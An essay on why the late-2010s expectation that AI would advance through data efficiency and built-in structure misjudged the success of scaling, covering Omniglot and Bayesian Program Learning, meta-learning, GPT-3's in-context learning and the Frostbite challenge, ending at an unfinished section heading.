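# Why the data-efficiency thesis of the late 2010s misjudged the rise of scaling

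## What the data-efficiency thesis claimed, and who held it

The data-efficiency thesis is the expectation, widespread among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and commentators between about 2015 and 2019, that AI would advance by needing less data. Its holders looked to built-in structure, reasoning with explicit symbols, or better ways of learning from unlabelled data. Many of them doubted that larger versions of existing systems would get much further. The name is a later label for several views that people held in different combinations. Most of the large advances of the following years came instead from scaling, in which laboratories enlarged their models, training data and computing power together and left the method largely unchanged.

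### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a value that depends on the sum. An image enters the bottom layer as pixel values, and in the top layer one unit's value might stand for "cat" and another's for "horse". Training adjusts the weights, which are called the network's parameters. Deep learning means using networks with many layers.

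Training begins with random weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and Google, helped to develop backpropagation, the standard training method. He explained it by first describing a slower method in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford's book of interviews with 23 prominent figures in the field. The slower method changes one weight a little, runs the network on a set of examples, and keeps the change if the answers get better. It then does the same for each of the other weights, and goes through all of them many times. This works, but very slowly. Backpropagation takes the difference between the network's output and the right answer, carries it backwards through the layers, and calculates for every weight at once whether a slightly higher or lower value would shrink the error. With a billion weights, that is about a billion times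 faster.

The calculation needs a right answer to compare with. In supervised learning, people provide it by labeling the data, for example by marking thousands or millions of pictures "dog" and a great many others "no dog". Ford estimated that supervised learning made up perhaps 95 percent of practical applications at the time. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, with a reward for success instead of labels. Unsupervised learning uses only raw material such as text or video, without labels or rewards.

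Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Each training example requires a forward and a backward pass through the weights, so compute grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples. In the position paper *Less (Data) Is More*, Greco, Polonioli and Tagliabue (2019), three employees of the San Francisco company Tooso, wrote that a deeper network has more parameters to tune, more parameters need more data, and more data needs more computing power.

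### People as the yardstick

In 2012 two of Hinton's students won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Their deep network nearly halved the error rate of the best earlier systems, and within two years, by Hinton's account, researchers on object recognition had all switched to neural networks. The method needed many labelled pictures. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that even the standard exercise of recognising handwritten digits had 60,000 training images, or 6,000 for each digit. A person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar written character from one example.

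The contrast was starker for AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Lake and colleagues, DeepMind first trained it on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts, then had it play 30 million games against itself. DeepMind repeated the self-play against successively stronger versions until the total reached 100 million games or more. Lee had probably played around 50,000 games in his life, about one two-thousandth as many. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said in his Packt Publishing interview that a person learns to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, whereas a car using the reinforcement learning of the day would have to go over a cliff 10,000 times before it learned not to.

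People showed that far less practice could be enough, so the huge quantities machines used looked like a defect that better science would remove. This view led to four separate claims: future systems would need less data; they would need symbolic or causal structure; learning without labels would replace learning with them; and scaling would soon stop improving results. A researcher could accept one and reject the rest, and several of the best-known did.

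### Less data

Greco and colleagues stated the thesis most flatly: "the future of A.I. is about *less* data, not more". Business readers had already heard a similar view from Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Baidu's AI program. In Axios' *Small, narrow — and revolutionary AI* (2018), he called big data "over-hyped" and expected small data to solve many problems, though only with more skilled teams. His examples were a factory with few defective parts to learn from and a hospital with few scans of a rare disease. Greco and colleagues also cited privacy law, which made accumulating data riskier, and online shops, where rare phrases account for more than half of all searches.

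All of this was true, but most of it concerned the places where people wanted to use AI, such as factories, which cannot collect a million defective parts. This does not mean that the most capable general systems will come from small datasets, because a laboratory building one can gather its data elsewhere.

The claim also conflated the total data a system needs with the data it needs to learn one more task. LeCun distinguished the two in the Packt Publishing interviews. A network needs thousands, possibly millions, of pictures when it first trains on images. Once it can recognise many kinds of object, it can learn to recognise cats from a few samples, with further training only in the top layers. So machines could come to learn new tasks from a few examples because they had already trained on more data than ever.

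Greco and colleagues considered this route, at least for language, and set it aside. Their test case was a chatbot that answers a company's payroll questions and has to work out that staff there call contractors "externals". Word representations learned from large text collections gave "internal", "externally" and "input" as the nearest neighbours of "external", none of which helped. The example fairly described one tool available in 2019, but it was weak evidence for a forecast.

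### Structure

The fullest argument for structure came from Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard. They contrasted two views of intelligence. In one, learning means finding patterns across many examples to predict labels or rewards. In the other, which they favoured, it means building models of the world that explain what happened and let the learner imagine what could have happened instead.

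They reasoned that people learn from fewer examples than networks do and get more from each one. Someone who has seen a single new character can recognise other versions of it, draw it, break it into strokes and invent further characters in the same style. When a learner goes that far beyond the data, prior knowledge has to make up the difference. Researchers call such knowledge an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some solutions before any data arrive. The four proposed that in people it includes an early grasp of physics and of other people's goals. At about two months, for example, infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another. The four added three ingredients that let people learn quickly: causal models, the ability to build new concepts from known parts, and experience of learning related things. They argued that machines would need these ingredients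 too if they were to learn and think like people.

One of their illustrations was PhysNet, a network Facebook researchers had trained to predict whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on synthetic images. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes for that single judgement, and it generalised only slightly, for instance from towers of three blocks to four. A person can also say what would happen if somebody removed a block, glued two together or made one out of lead.

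A reviewer objected that the comparison is unfair, since a human adult brings years of experience to every new task and the network starts from nothing. The four agreed, and replied that this was their own point, because machines lack that rich starting point. They took no position on whether people are born with the ingredients or acquire them. The article is therefore persuasive as a description of human learning but much less decisive as a forecast, because if experience can supply the ingredients, a plain network with enough experience might acquire them too.

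Lake and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers still hoped that much larger datasets, richer tasks and far more computing power would be sufficient. "We can sympathize with that hope," they wrote, and they thought it deserved exploration, but they were not sure it was realistic. They reasoned that training adjusts the weights inside a fixed design, whereas evolution had altered the design itself over millions of years, with many dead ends. Building the same representations from scratch by adjusting weights might be unfeasible "regardless of how much training data are available". They offered this as a possibility and cited no experiment for it, though more turned out to depend on it than on any of their other claims.

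They also limited the article to AI modeled on human thought, and said it had little bearing on other approaches. Greco and colleagues nevertheless listed it among the challenges to the view that deep learning is the ultimate approach.

What structure buys, and what it costs, is easy to see in the scheme that Greco and colleagues proposed for their payroll chatbot. When a user types "externals", the bot offers a list of names and asks for an example, and the user picks John Contractor. For each candidate meaning *h* and the choices *X* that users have made so far, the bot applies Bayes' rule:

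P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

The prior, P(h), comes from a graph that sorts the company's suppliers into kinds, and favours the more distinctive concepts. The likelihood, P(X | h), is 1 divided by the number of entries the concept covers, raised to the power of the number of choices. Suppose "contractor" covers three entries and "supplier" nine. One choice of a contractor then favours the narrower meaning by 3 to 1, and two choices favour it by 9 to 1, before the prior is applied. Two clicks can be enough because the bot only has to choose between a few concepts already in the graph. The demonstration used toy data and three levels of meaning, and the reduction in data depends on having a suitable graph for every new subject.

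Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and the best-known critic of deep learning, wanted more structure built in, and had drawn up a list of ten things that included symbol manipulation, causality and the principle that objects move along connected paths. The pioneers of deep learning accepted some built-in structure but disputed what kind it should be. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal agreed in the Packt Publishing interviews that current systems lacked basic ingredients, such as an understanding of cause and effect, but he expected to supply them through new neural network designs and rejected a hybrid with older, rule-based AI. LeCun thought that hardwired structure might be useful in the short term because there was not yet a good general method of learning. Hinton dismissed hybrids altogether, comparing their advocates to a car maker who concedes that electric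 motors are good and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine.

### Learning without labels

There was far more agreement on labels. Ford called unsupervised learning one of the most promising avenues in AI and thought a real breakthrough would be one of the biggest events in the field so far. Bengio said it was one of the areas where researchers were not doing well. LeCun, who preferred the term self-supervised learning, considered it the main obstacle. He said babies learn an enormous amount about the world by watching it, before anyone can tell them what a cat is, and nobody knew how to make a machine do the same. He guessed that a breakthrough might come in two years and then need ten more to work properly, or that the whole thing might take ten or twenty.

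These researchers were right that the problem was important, but less clear about what a solution would learn from. LeCun talked of machines learning how the world works from YouTube videos, and regarded language as a by-product of intelligence. Bengio thought it hard for a computer to learn what words mean by reading "lots and lots of text", and wanted to tie sentences to images, videos or objects. Lake and colleagues considered language central to the eventual project, but hoped to understand infants' abilities first because they believed that language builds on them.

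Hinton came closest to anticipating what followed. When Ford asked him in the Packt Publishing interviews whether the field still had to solve unsupervised learning, he answered that the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning was less sharp than people assumed. If a network has to predict the next word of a text, that word is the label, so nobody has to attach one and the ordinary methods of supervised learning apply. The large language models of the following years were trained on this task. But Hinton was explaining a point of terminology and did not present next-word prediction as the route to general ability.

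### The end of scaling

The claim that scaling would soon stop being worthwhile had a mild form and a strong one. In the mild form, more data and compute would help but could not be enough. Bengio held this view. When asked about errors in computer-written image captions, he blamed both a shortage of training data and the lack of fundamental advances. Marcus doubted that more data alone would make a self-driving car accurate enough to drive in Manhattan.

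In its strong form, the thesis held that the gains were already drying up. Greco and colleagues reported "a general consensus" that improvements were flattening fast, for which they cited a single 2017 tweet by François Chollet, a Google researcher. They also pointed out that the error rate on ImageNet fell to about the human level of 5 percent between 2011 and 2014, while the error rate on the Winograd challenge, a test of language understanding, came nowhere near that level between 2014 and 2017.

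Neither series is strong evidence. An error rate that has reached the human level has little room left to fall, so flattening there reflects the test more than the method. The language series stopped two years before the paper appeared, a long gap in a fast-moving field. Greco and colleagues even cited two works that pointed the other way. One was a 2017 Baidu study of how error falls as data grow, and the other was OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word. They used the Baidu study only to support the remark that deep learning exploits large datasets, and cited the OpenAI paper as an example of people wondering what place AI would leave for them.

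Hao (2019) gave a broader version of the forecast in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine's staff downloaded the abstract of every paper in the AI section of a large open archive, up to November 18, 2018, and counted the words in them. With help from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, Hao then placed the results in a longer history in which a different technique dominated each period: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos expected the 2020s to follow the same pattern, which would mean that the era of deep learning might soon end.

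The counts do not support this rule. They reach back only to 1993 and cover, as Hao warned, a fraction of each year's work. The largest change in that period was that "logic", "constraint" and "rule" became less common while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common, and Hao reported no reversal. The rule rests on six cases, and Hao's explanations of the more recent changes did not depend on the decade. In her account, knowledge-based systems declined because they needed too many hand-written rules, and deep learning rose because it won the ImageNet contest by more than 10 percentage points. A successor would presumably have needed a similar victory, and neither Hao nor Domingos named a candidate.

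### Was there a consensus?

Ford interviewed 23 leading figures between February and August 2018 and warned readers of the Packt Publishing volume that they would not often find broad consensus. He divided his subjects roughly into people who had built deep learning and people who were agnostic or critical and saw it as one tool among many. The critics did not speak for the field. LeCun, who had debated Marcus on the day of his interview, told Ford that Marcus's view was not particularly well accepted among researchers. By then, neural networks had overtaken rival learning methods in the abstracts that Hao counted. Most people in machine learning were using the method whose limits they were discussing, so the thesis was a view about what would come next.

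Some people openly disagreed. Hinton responded to talk of hype by saying that deep learning already ran speech recognition, photo search and Google's translations, and that a promise already kept is not hype. The investor Frank Chen of Andreessen Horowitz told Axios that deep learning was in the second or third year of a 40-year run, but he meant that companies had decades of work ahead in applying existing techniques, which could be true even if research halted. The researchers whom Lake and colleagues described as hoping for bigger datasets and more computing power were betting on scale itself.

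Ford's sample is also a reason for caution. He chose his subjects for their prominence, so the interviews are good evidence mainly of what established leaders thought. He admitted that any such list is subjective. Seven of them had worked for Google or its parent company, and none worked at OpenAI, which would soon bet more heavily on scale than any other laboratory.

Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Marcus all thought that AI was missing something important, but they agreed on little else. Bengio, borrowing a metaphor from LeCun, said the field had been climbing a hill and could see other hills behind it as it neared the top. Marcus wanted symbols and innate knowledge, Bengio wanted causal reasoning inside neural networks, and LeCun wanted a way for machines to learn by watching. Hinton had the most faith in existing neural networks, and he remarked that advanced AI might have to divide a huge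 amount of data among many communicating systems. But his latest project was a new design called Capsules, and he expected it to be "quite a long time" before large networks could reason as well as people.

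## Learning a new character from one example

In 2016, Lake, Ullman and their co-authors argued that people learn more from one written character than a neural network learns from thousands. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, published by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum in *Science* in December 2015, had already described a machine that came close to people at learning a character from one example. The machine became the showpiece of research on few-shot learning, which means learning a new task or category from a handful of examples (one-shot learning if there is only one). It was also the best evidence for the belief that built-in structure was the way to achieve few-shot learning.

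### The Omniglot test

The three researchers built Omniglot, a collection of 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images. ImageNet has fewer categories (1,000) but many more images of each (about 1,200).

In the main test, a participant sees one picture of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. Forty people recruited online were wrong 4.5% of the time, and they could probably have done better, since they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A program that simply compared the shapes had an error rate of 38.8%.

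### Characters as programs

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the method developed by Lake and his colleagues, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. To invent a character, BPL first picks at random how many strokes it will have and how many smaller movements each stroke will contain, in proportions learned from real alphabets. It chooses the movements from a library of basic pen actions, with each choice depending on the one before. Then it bends and scales the movements, and places each stroke at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or separately. The resulting program defines a type of character. Running it produces a pixel image of one handwritten copy, with a slight wobble in the strokes and a slight stretch or tilt of the whole.

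In symbols, if ψ is the recipe, θm the particular pen movements behind copy number m, and Im the image that results, then

P(ψ, θ1 … θM, I1 … IM) = P(ψ) × ∏ P(Im | θm) × P(θm | ψ)

The product runs over all M copies. P(ψ) is high for recipes that resemble real characters, P(θm | ψ) is high for movements that stay close to the recipe, and P(Im | θm) is high for images those movements would plausibly leave on the page.

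BPL learns a new character by running this process backwards. Given one image, a fast procedure proposes many ways a pen could have traced it, and a slower search improves the most promising ones. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, BPL adjusts the best of these to fit the second image and computes how probable that image is, given the first. In an example from the paper, the matching image had a log-probability of −646, compared with −1,276 and −1,794 for images of two other characters.

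BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.5% for an ordinary image-recognition network and 8.0% for a Siamese network, which other researchers had trained to judge whether two pictures show the same thing. When Lake and colleagues limited BPL to one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, no better than the ordinary network's. When they instead removed part of what BPL had learned from other alphabets, its error rate rose to 11.0%. BPL could also draw new copies of a character. Judges who saw nine copies drawn by people beside nine drawn by BPL identified the machine's set 52% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

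These results are impressive, but before BPL learned any character from one example, it had trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, with 20 drawings of each, or 19,280 in total. It had the pen movements as well as the images, while the networks trained on the images alone. Its designers had also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes made by a pen. That knowledge is correct, and it is why the method needs so few examples, but it does not help with photographs of dogs. They hoped to extend the approach to speech, gestures and tools, each of which would need its own model of how it is produced.

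In their most telling experiment, Lake and his colleagues cut the training alphabets from 30 to five, closer to what a person might know. BPL's error rate hardly rose, at 4.3% and 4.0% on two different selections of alphabets, while the ordinary network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. The researchers credited BPL's performance to causal models, reusable parts and learning to learn, which Lake would recommend again in 2016. They expected that neural networks might meet the challenge by adopting the same three ingredients.

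### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA

The start-up Vicarious, in Union City, California, made a similar bet with a commercial product in mind. In 2013 it claimed its software could solve 90% of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter images that websites use to tell people from programs. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented CAPTCHAs, had by then received as many as 50 such claims, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Critics wanted Vicarious to publish a paper, but it did not do so at the time.

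*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* appeared in October 2017, also in Science. It describes the Recursive Cortical Network, which represents how the parts of a shape fit together and can therefore separate overlapping letters. The model beat deep networks on a benchmark of text in natural scenes with 300 times less training data. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, told Live Science that evolution had built a "scaffold" over millions of years and that the company was putting this structure into its model so that it could learn quickly. On Omniglot the model had an error rate of 7.3%, about half that of the ordinary network and about twice that of BPL.

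Letters again suited the model, because a letter's identity depends on its outline, and a model designed to represent outlines needs few examples. This advantage did not lead Vicarious to general AI. Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, later bought Vicarious, whose website is now titled "Intrinsic + Vicarious".

### Practising on small problems

Most machine learning researchers used Omniglot differently. They tried to train networks to learn quickly, an approach they called meta-learning. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, explain the idea in terms of what a network practises. Ordinary training rewards a network for naming the categories in its training set, but not for learning a new category from one picture. Meta-learning trains the network on many small problems, called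 episodes. Each episode provides a few labelled examples and some new images to classify, and the labels can change from one episode to the next, so memorising them doesn't help.

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues applied this in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). Their network turns each image into a list of numbers and compares the new image's list with those of the labelled examples. It then chooses a label, giving the most similar examples the most influence. A new character can be added to the set of examples without changing the network's weights. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that a network copes far better with single examples when it has been trained on exactly that task.

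Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, does change the weights. It looks for a starting point from which a little ordinary training goes a long way. For each practice task it takes the current starting weights θ and adjusts them on the few examples:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the error on those examples, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the step size. MAML then measures the error of θ′ on further examples of the same task and changes θ to reduce that error. After many tasks, θ is a good starting point for learning the next one.

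Both methods had low error rates on Omniglot, but on an easier test. Vinyals and colleagues mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and quadrupled the number of training characters by counting a character rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a new one. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) compared the results and retrained one leading method, prototypical networks (a close relative of matching networks), on the original problem.

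| Errors (%) | Original test, 30 alphabets | Original test, 5 alphabets | Original test, rotated characters added | Mixed alphabets, rotated characters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary network | 13.5 | 23.2 | – | – |
| Vicarious's model | 7.3 | – | – | – |
| Matching networks | – | – | – | 6.2 |
| MAML | – | – | – | 4.2 |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7 | 30.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
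| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5 | 2.5 |

On the original test, a method designed for one-shot learning did no better than the ordinary network of 2015, and it did worse when trained on five alphabets. Lake and colleagues took this as support for building structure into models, and the results did support that for small amounts of data.

The last row shows the opposite. The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that looks back and forth between two images, made fewer errors than either BPL or people. It had far more training data because its designers had added randomly distorted images to the rotated characters. Lake and his co-authors objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets. That is a good objection if the aim is to learn as people do, but anyone who only wanted the lowest error rate could now get it by generating more data.

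### The ordinary network again

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) found that two simple baselines were competitive with the specialised methods, though neither had practised on small problems. The first is a network trained in the usual way to name a large set of categories. It then gets a new top layer for the new categories, and only that layer is trained on the few examples. The second differs only in its top layer, which compares the angle between an image's features and a stored direction for each category. If practice on small problems was what made few-shot learning work, both baselines should have lagged well behind.

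Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, went further. They pretrained a network on all the training categories at once, put a simple linear classifier on top, and beat the best few-shot methods. Their argument was essentially the same whether or not the pretraining used labels. Tenenbaum, one of BPL's three inventors, was a co-author. In *Meta-Baseline* (2020), training an ordinary classifier first and then adding meta-learning gave nearly 10% higher one-shot accuracy than training prototypical networks on episodes from scratch.

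This suggested that a network learned new categories quickly mainly because broad training had given it good general features. But these were image networks of modest size, and the new categories resembled the old ones. None of the experiments showed that a much larger network would also learn new kinds of task.

### GPT-3

Like Omniglot, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) was motivated by the observation that people can do a new task after a brief instruction or a couple of examples, while machines needed thousands. Pranav Shyam, a co-author, had designed the attentive recurrent comparator. OpenAI kept the design of its earlier GPT-2 almost unchanged and made the model more than a hundred times bigger, without building in strokes or grammar.

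GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters for every word. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) on 300 billion tokens of text. About 60% of that text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that people had linked to, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens, which made it possible to separate the effect of size from that of data.

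The usual procedure at the time was fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the task into the text that the model had to continue. In the zero-shot condition, the text held only an instruction, such as to translate English into French. The one-shot condition added one worked example, and the few-shot condition included as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once, typically 10 to 100. Doing a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

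The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for SuperGLUE, where it gives an average over eight language tasks. The last column gives the best earlier results, which come from systems fine-tuned for the task, except on LAMBADA.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
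| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SuperGLUE | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuned systems still beat GPT-3 more often than not. The SuperGLUE result mattered most for the debate about data, because GPT-3 reached it with 32 examples per task, 256 in all. BERT-Large, a strong pretrained model from 2018, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. LAMBADA mattered because other researchers had just pointed out that doubling a model's size had gained only 1.5 points on it, and had argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 gained eight points with no examples and 18 with a few. Part of the larger gain came from the examples showing that the answer should be a single closing word, information that earlier models did not have.

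On most tasks, the examples also helped larger models more, which widened the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition right about half the time, and the full model got it right every time.

GPT-3's scores were open to suspicion because a model trained on web text may have been trained on the test items too. A fault in OpenAI's filter had left some of them in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore removed every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model again. Most results barely changed, though the researchers marked a few as doubtful. Of 2,000 three-digit additions, only 17 appeared in the training data. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 32 examples, and it could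 not reverse the letters of a word.

### Where in-context learning comes from

Nobody at OpenAI had programmed GPT-3 to learn from examples, or given it episodes as Vinyals had. Irie and Lake argue that ordinary text supplies such episodes. When a page introduces an unfamiliar term and then uses it again, or lists a dozen items in the same format, a model can predict the text better if it picks up the pattern at once. On this account, predicting the next word is a form of meta-learning. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) distinguishes two learning processes in one network, a slow one that sets the weights during training and a fast one that takes place while the network processes its input. The fast process can have different properties from the slow one, including preferences that the designers never built in.

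*UniICL* (2026) lists three explanations of what the fast process does. In the Bayesian explanation, the model has learned in training that texts come in many kinds, and it uses the examples as evidence about which kind it is reading, much as BPL weighs recipes. The second explanation involves induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Sedol" followed "Lee" before, it will probably do so again. A softer version of the same operation matches things that are only similar. The third is implicit gradient descent, in which the network's layers do something equivalent to a few steps of ordinary training on the examples, with temporary values in place of weights.

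GPT-3's results suggest that "few-shot learning" covers several different processes. Its score for translating French into English rose from 21.2 with no example to 33.7 with one, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with human translations. One pair of sentences can't teach French, so the model must have used the example to identify the task and relied on French it had already learned. Removing random symbols from words looks more like learning, because such puzzles are rare on the web. GPT-3 did this correctly 8% of the time without examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Brown and colleagues thought that tasks range from recognizing a familiar task to learning a new one, and did not know where most tasks fall in that range.

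In-context learning can also fade with more training data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, on Omniglot characters, of which 20 were common and 1,603 rare. The network first learned to use the examples in its input for the rare characters. With more training data it did this less, presumably because it could by then store the rare characters in its weights.

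Researchers developed these explanations largely by studying small networks or artificial tasks, and the explanations do not yet form a theory of large networks. They do not predict which tasks a given model will learn from examples, or how many examples it will need. They also do not explain why GPT-3 could learn to clean up words but did not benefit from 32 comparisons of word meanings, or why two-digit addition became reliable only in the largest version.

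### What to count

Was GPT-3 data-efficient? It needed 32 examples where BERT-Large needed thousands, and it had read 300 billion tokens beforehand. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that pretraining uses N examples once and that each later task takes k more, while training a separate system from scratch takes m examples per task. After T tasks the totals are

pretraining: N + kT  from scratch: mT

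If m is larger than k, pretraining has used less data in total once T exceeds N / (m − k).

As a rough illustration, if every 100 tokens of GPT-3's training text count as one example, N is 3 billion. If k is 32 and m is 15,000, roughly the SuperGLUE training data divided by its eight tasks, the turning point is 3,000,000,000 / 14,968, or about 200,000 tasks. That is far more than a research group with eight tasks would need, but few for a model with millions of users. The calculation assumes that both routes reach the same quality, which GPT-3 often did not. It also ignores that laboratories replace their models, and each replacement requires N examples again, though much of the text can be the same.

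The answer also depends on what counts as data. If only labelled examples count, N is zero and pretraining comes out ahead from the first task. That is the natural way to count for Andrew Ng's factory with its few defective parts, because the factory does not have to supply the web text. BPL also fits the formula, with N = 19,280 drawings and k = 1. Its N is tiny because its inventors built in by hand what a network would have had to learn from data, and their knowledge of pens is not counted.

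Defenders of the data-efficiency thesis can reply that models should be compared with people, who learn from far less data. Irie and Lake estimate that the best language models train on trillions of words of text, while a child learns language from millions of words of speech, a roughly million-fold difference. Brown and colleagues conceded that GPT-3 had seen far more text than a person does in a lifetime, and named this poor sample efficiency as a limitation that future research should address.

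The comparison is inexact, because a child also sees, hears and handles the things that people talk about, and no child learns to answer questions on most of Wikipedia. But these differences hardly account for a factor of a million, and Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning system trained on the kind and quantity of experience that a child has. Lake's question about human learning is therefore still open, but the forecast that people drew from it, that machines would have to solve this problem before they could learn new tasks quickly, was wrong.

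### Characters and images since

In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built a harder replacement for the Omniglot classification test because recent methods had become almost perfect on it. That assessment best fits the popular version of the test, which mixes alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) noted that most published work used this version, and that Omniglot's creators still considered the original unsolved by neural networks without heavy data augmentation.

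Models have also improved at drawing. In 2019, Lake and his colleagues doubted that drawings by the networks of the day would fool a human judge. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) tested 1,320 models trained on Omniglot and 1,212 trained on a set of quick sketches. Each model drew new versions of something it had seen once, and the paper scored the drawings for variety and for how easily they could be recognised. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step, came closest to people.

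General-purpose models now accept images, so in principle anybody can show one a new character and ask for it again. *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025) presents Rosetta, a specialised model that does this for whole sequences of unfamiliar script, given a few examples and no retraining. The general models are less dependable with new visual material. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) has 102 tasks that require a model to learn a rule or procedure from pictures and text and apply it to a new image. The best system in May 2026, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 27 of them. Many of its failures were near misses, such as one wrong coordinate or a skipped step. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* describes a marked improvement with images in two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

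How much vision-language models learn from example images is still in dispute. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), several studies have found that most of the improvement comes from the accompanying text and the format, and that some apparent gains come from copying or from choosing the most common answer. Reading tests in *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) give a similar impression. Even the strongest models failed on text beyond about thirty scripts, and how well they read a script depended on how much of it their pretraining data included.

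## Learning a game or a robot skill from little practice

GPT-3 could do a new task from a few examples because it had already trained on text that people had put on the web for other reasons. An agent that has to master a new video game, or a robot that has to stack blocks, usually has no such data and must produce its own by trying things out. This is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to collect more reward, such as points in a game, in the long run. Every example has to come from practice, so the data-efficiency thesis should have held here if it held anywhere.

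### The Frostbite Challenge

Besides the written characters, Lake and colleagues set machines a second challenge, the 1983 Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo against the clock by jumping between drifting ice floes while avoiding bears, geese and the water. DeepMind had trained its deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 Atari games, using only the screen's pixels and the score. It reached human level on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several jumps ahead.

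DQN's network estimates Q(s, a), the total score to expect from now on if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training shifts the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Most of this target is an estimate, and the estimates are useless at the start. A reward's effect spreads back through them one move at a time, which takes a lot of play.

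DeepMind trained DQN on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours of play, and it scored less than 10% as much as a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score. The version that reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, while random play gets about 1.5%.

Ullman and Tenenbaum also tried the game themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practising for at most 20 minutes, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single sessions, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. The test was informal and both players knew what they hoped to show, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

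Lake and colleagues inferred that people and DQN might learn different kinds of knowledge, or learn in different ways. They speculated that a person quickly works out what the goal is, which objects are dangerous and how things move, and then plans with that knowledge. Someone who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, with hardly any further practice. DQN would need retraining for each new goal, and they expected that even changing the objects' colours would make it play far worse.

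### Irpan's essay

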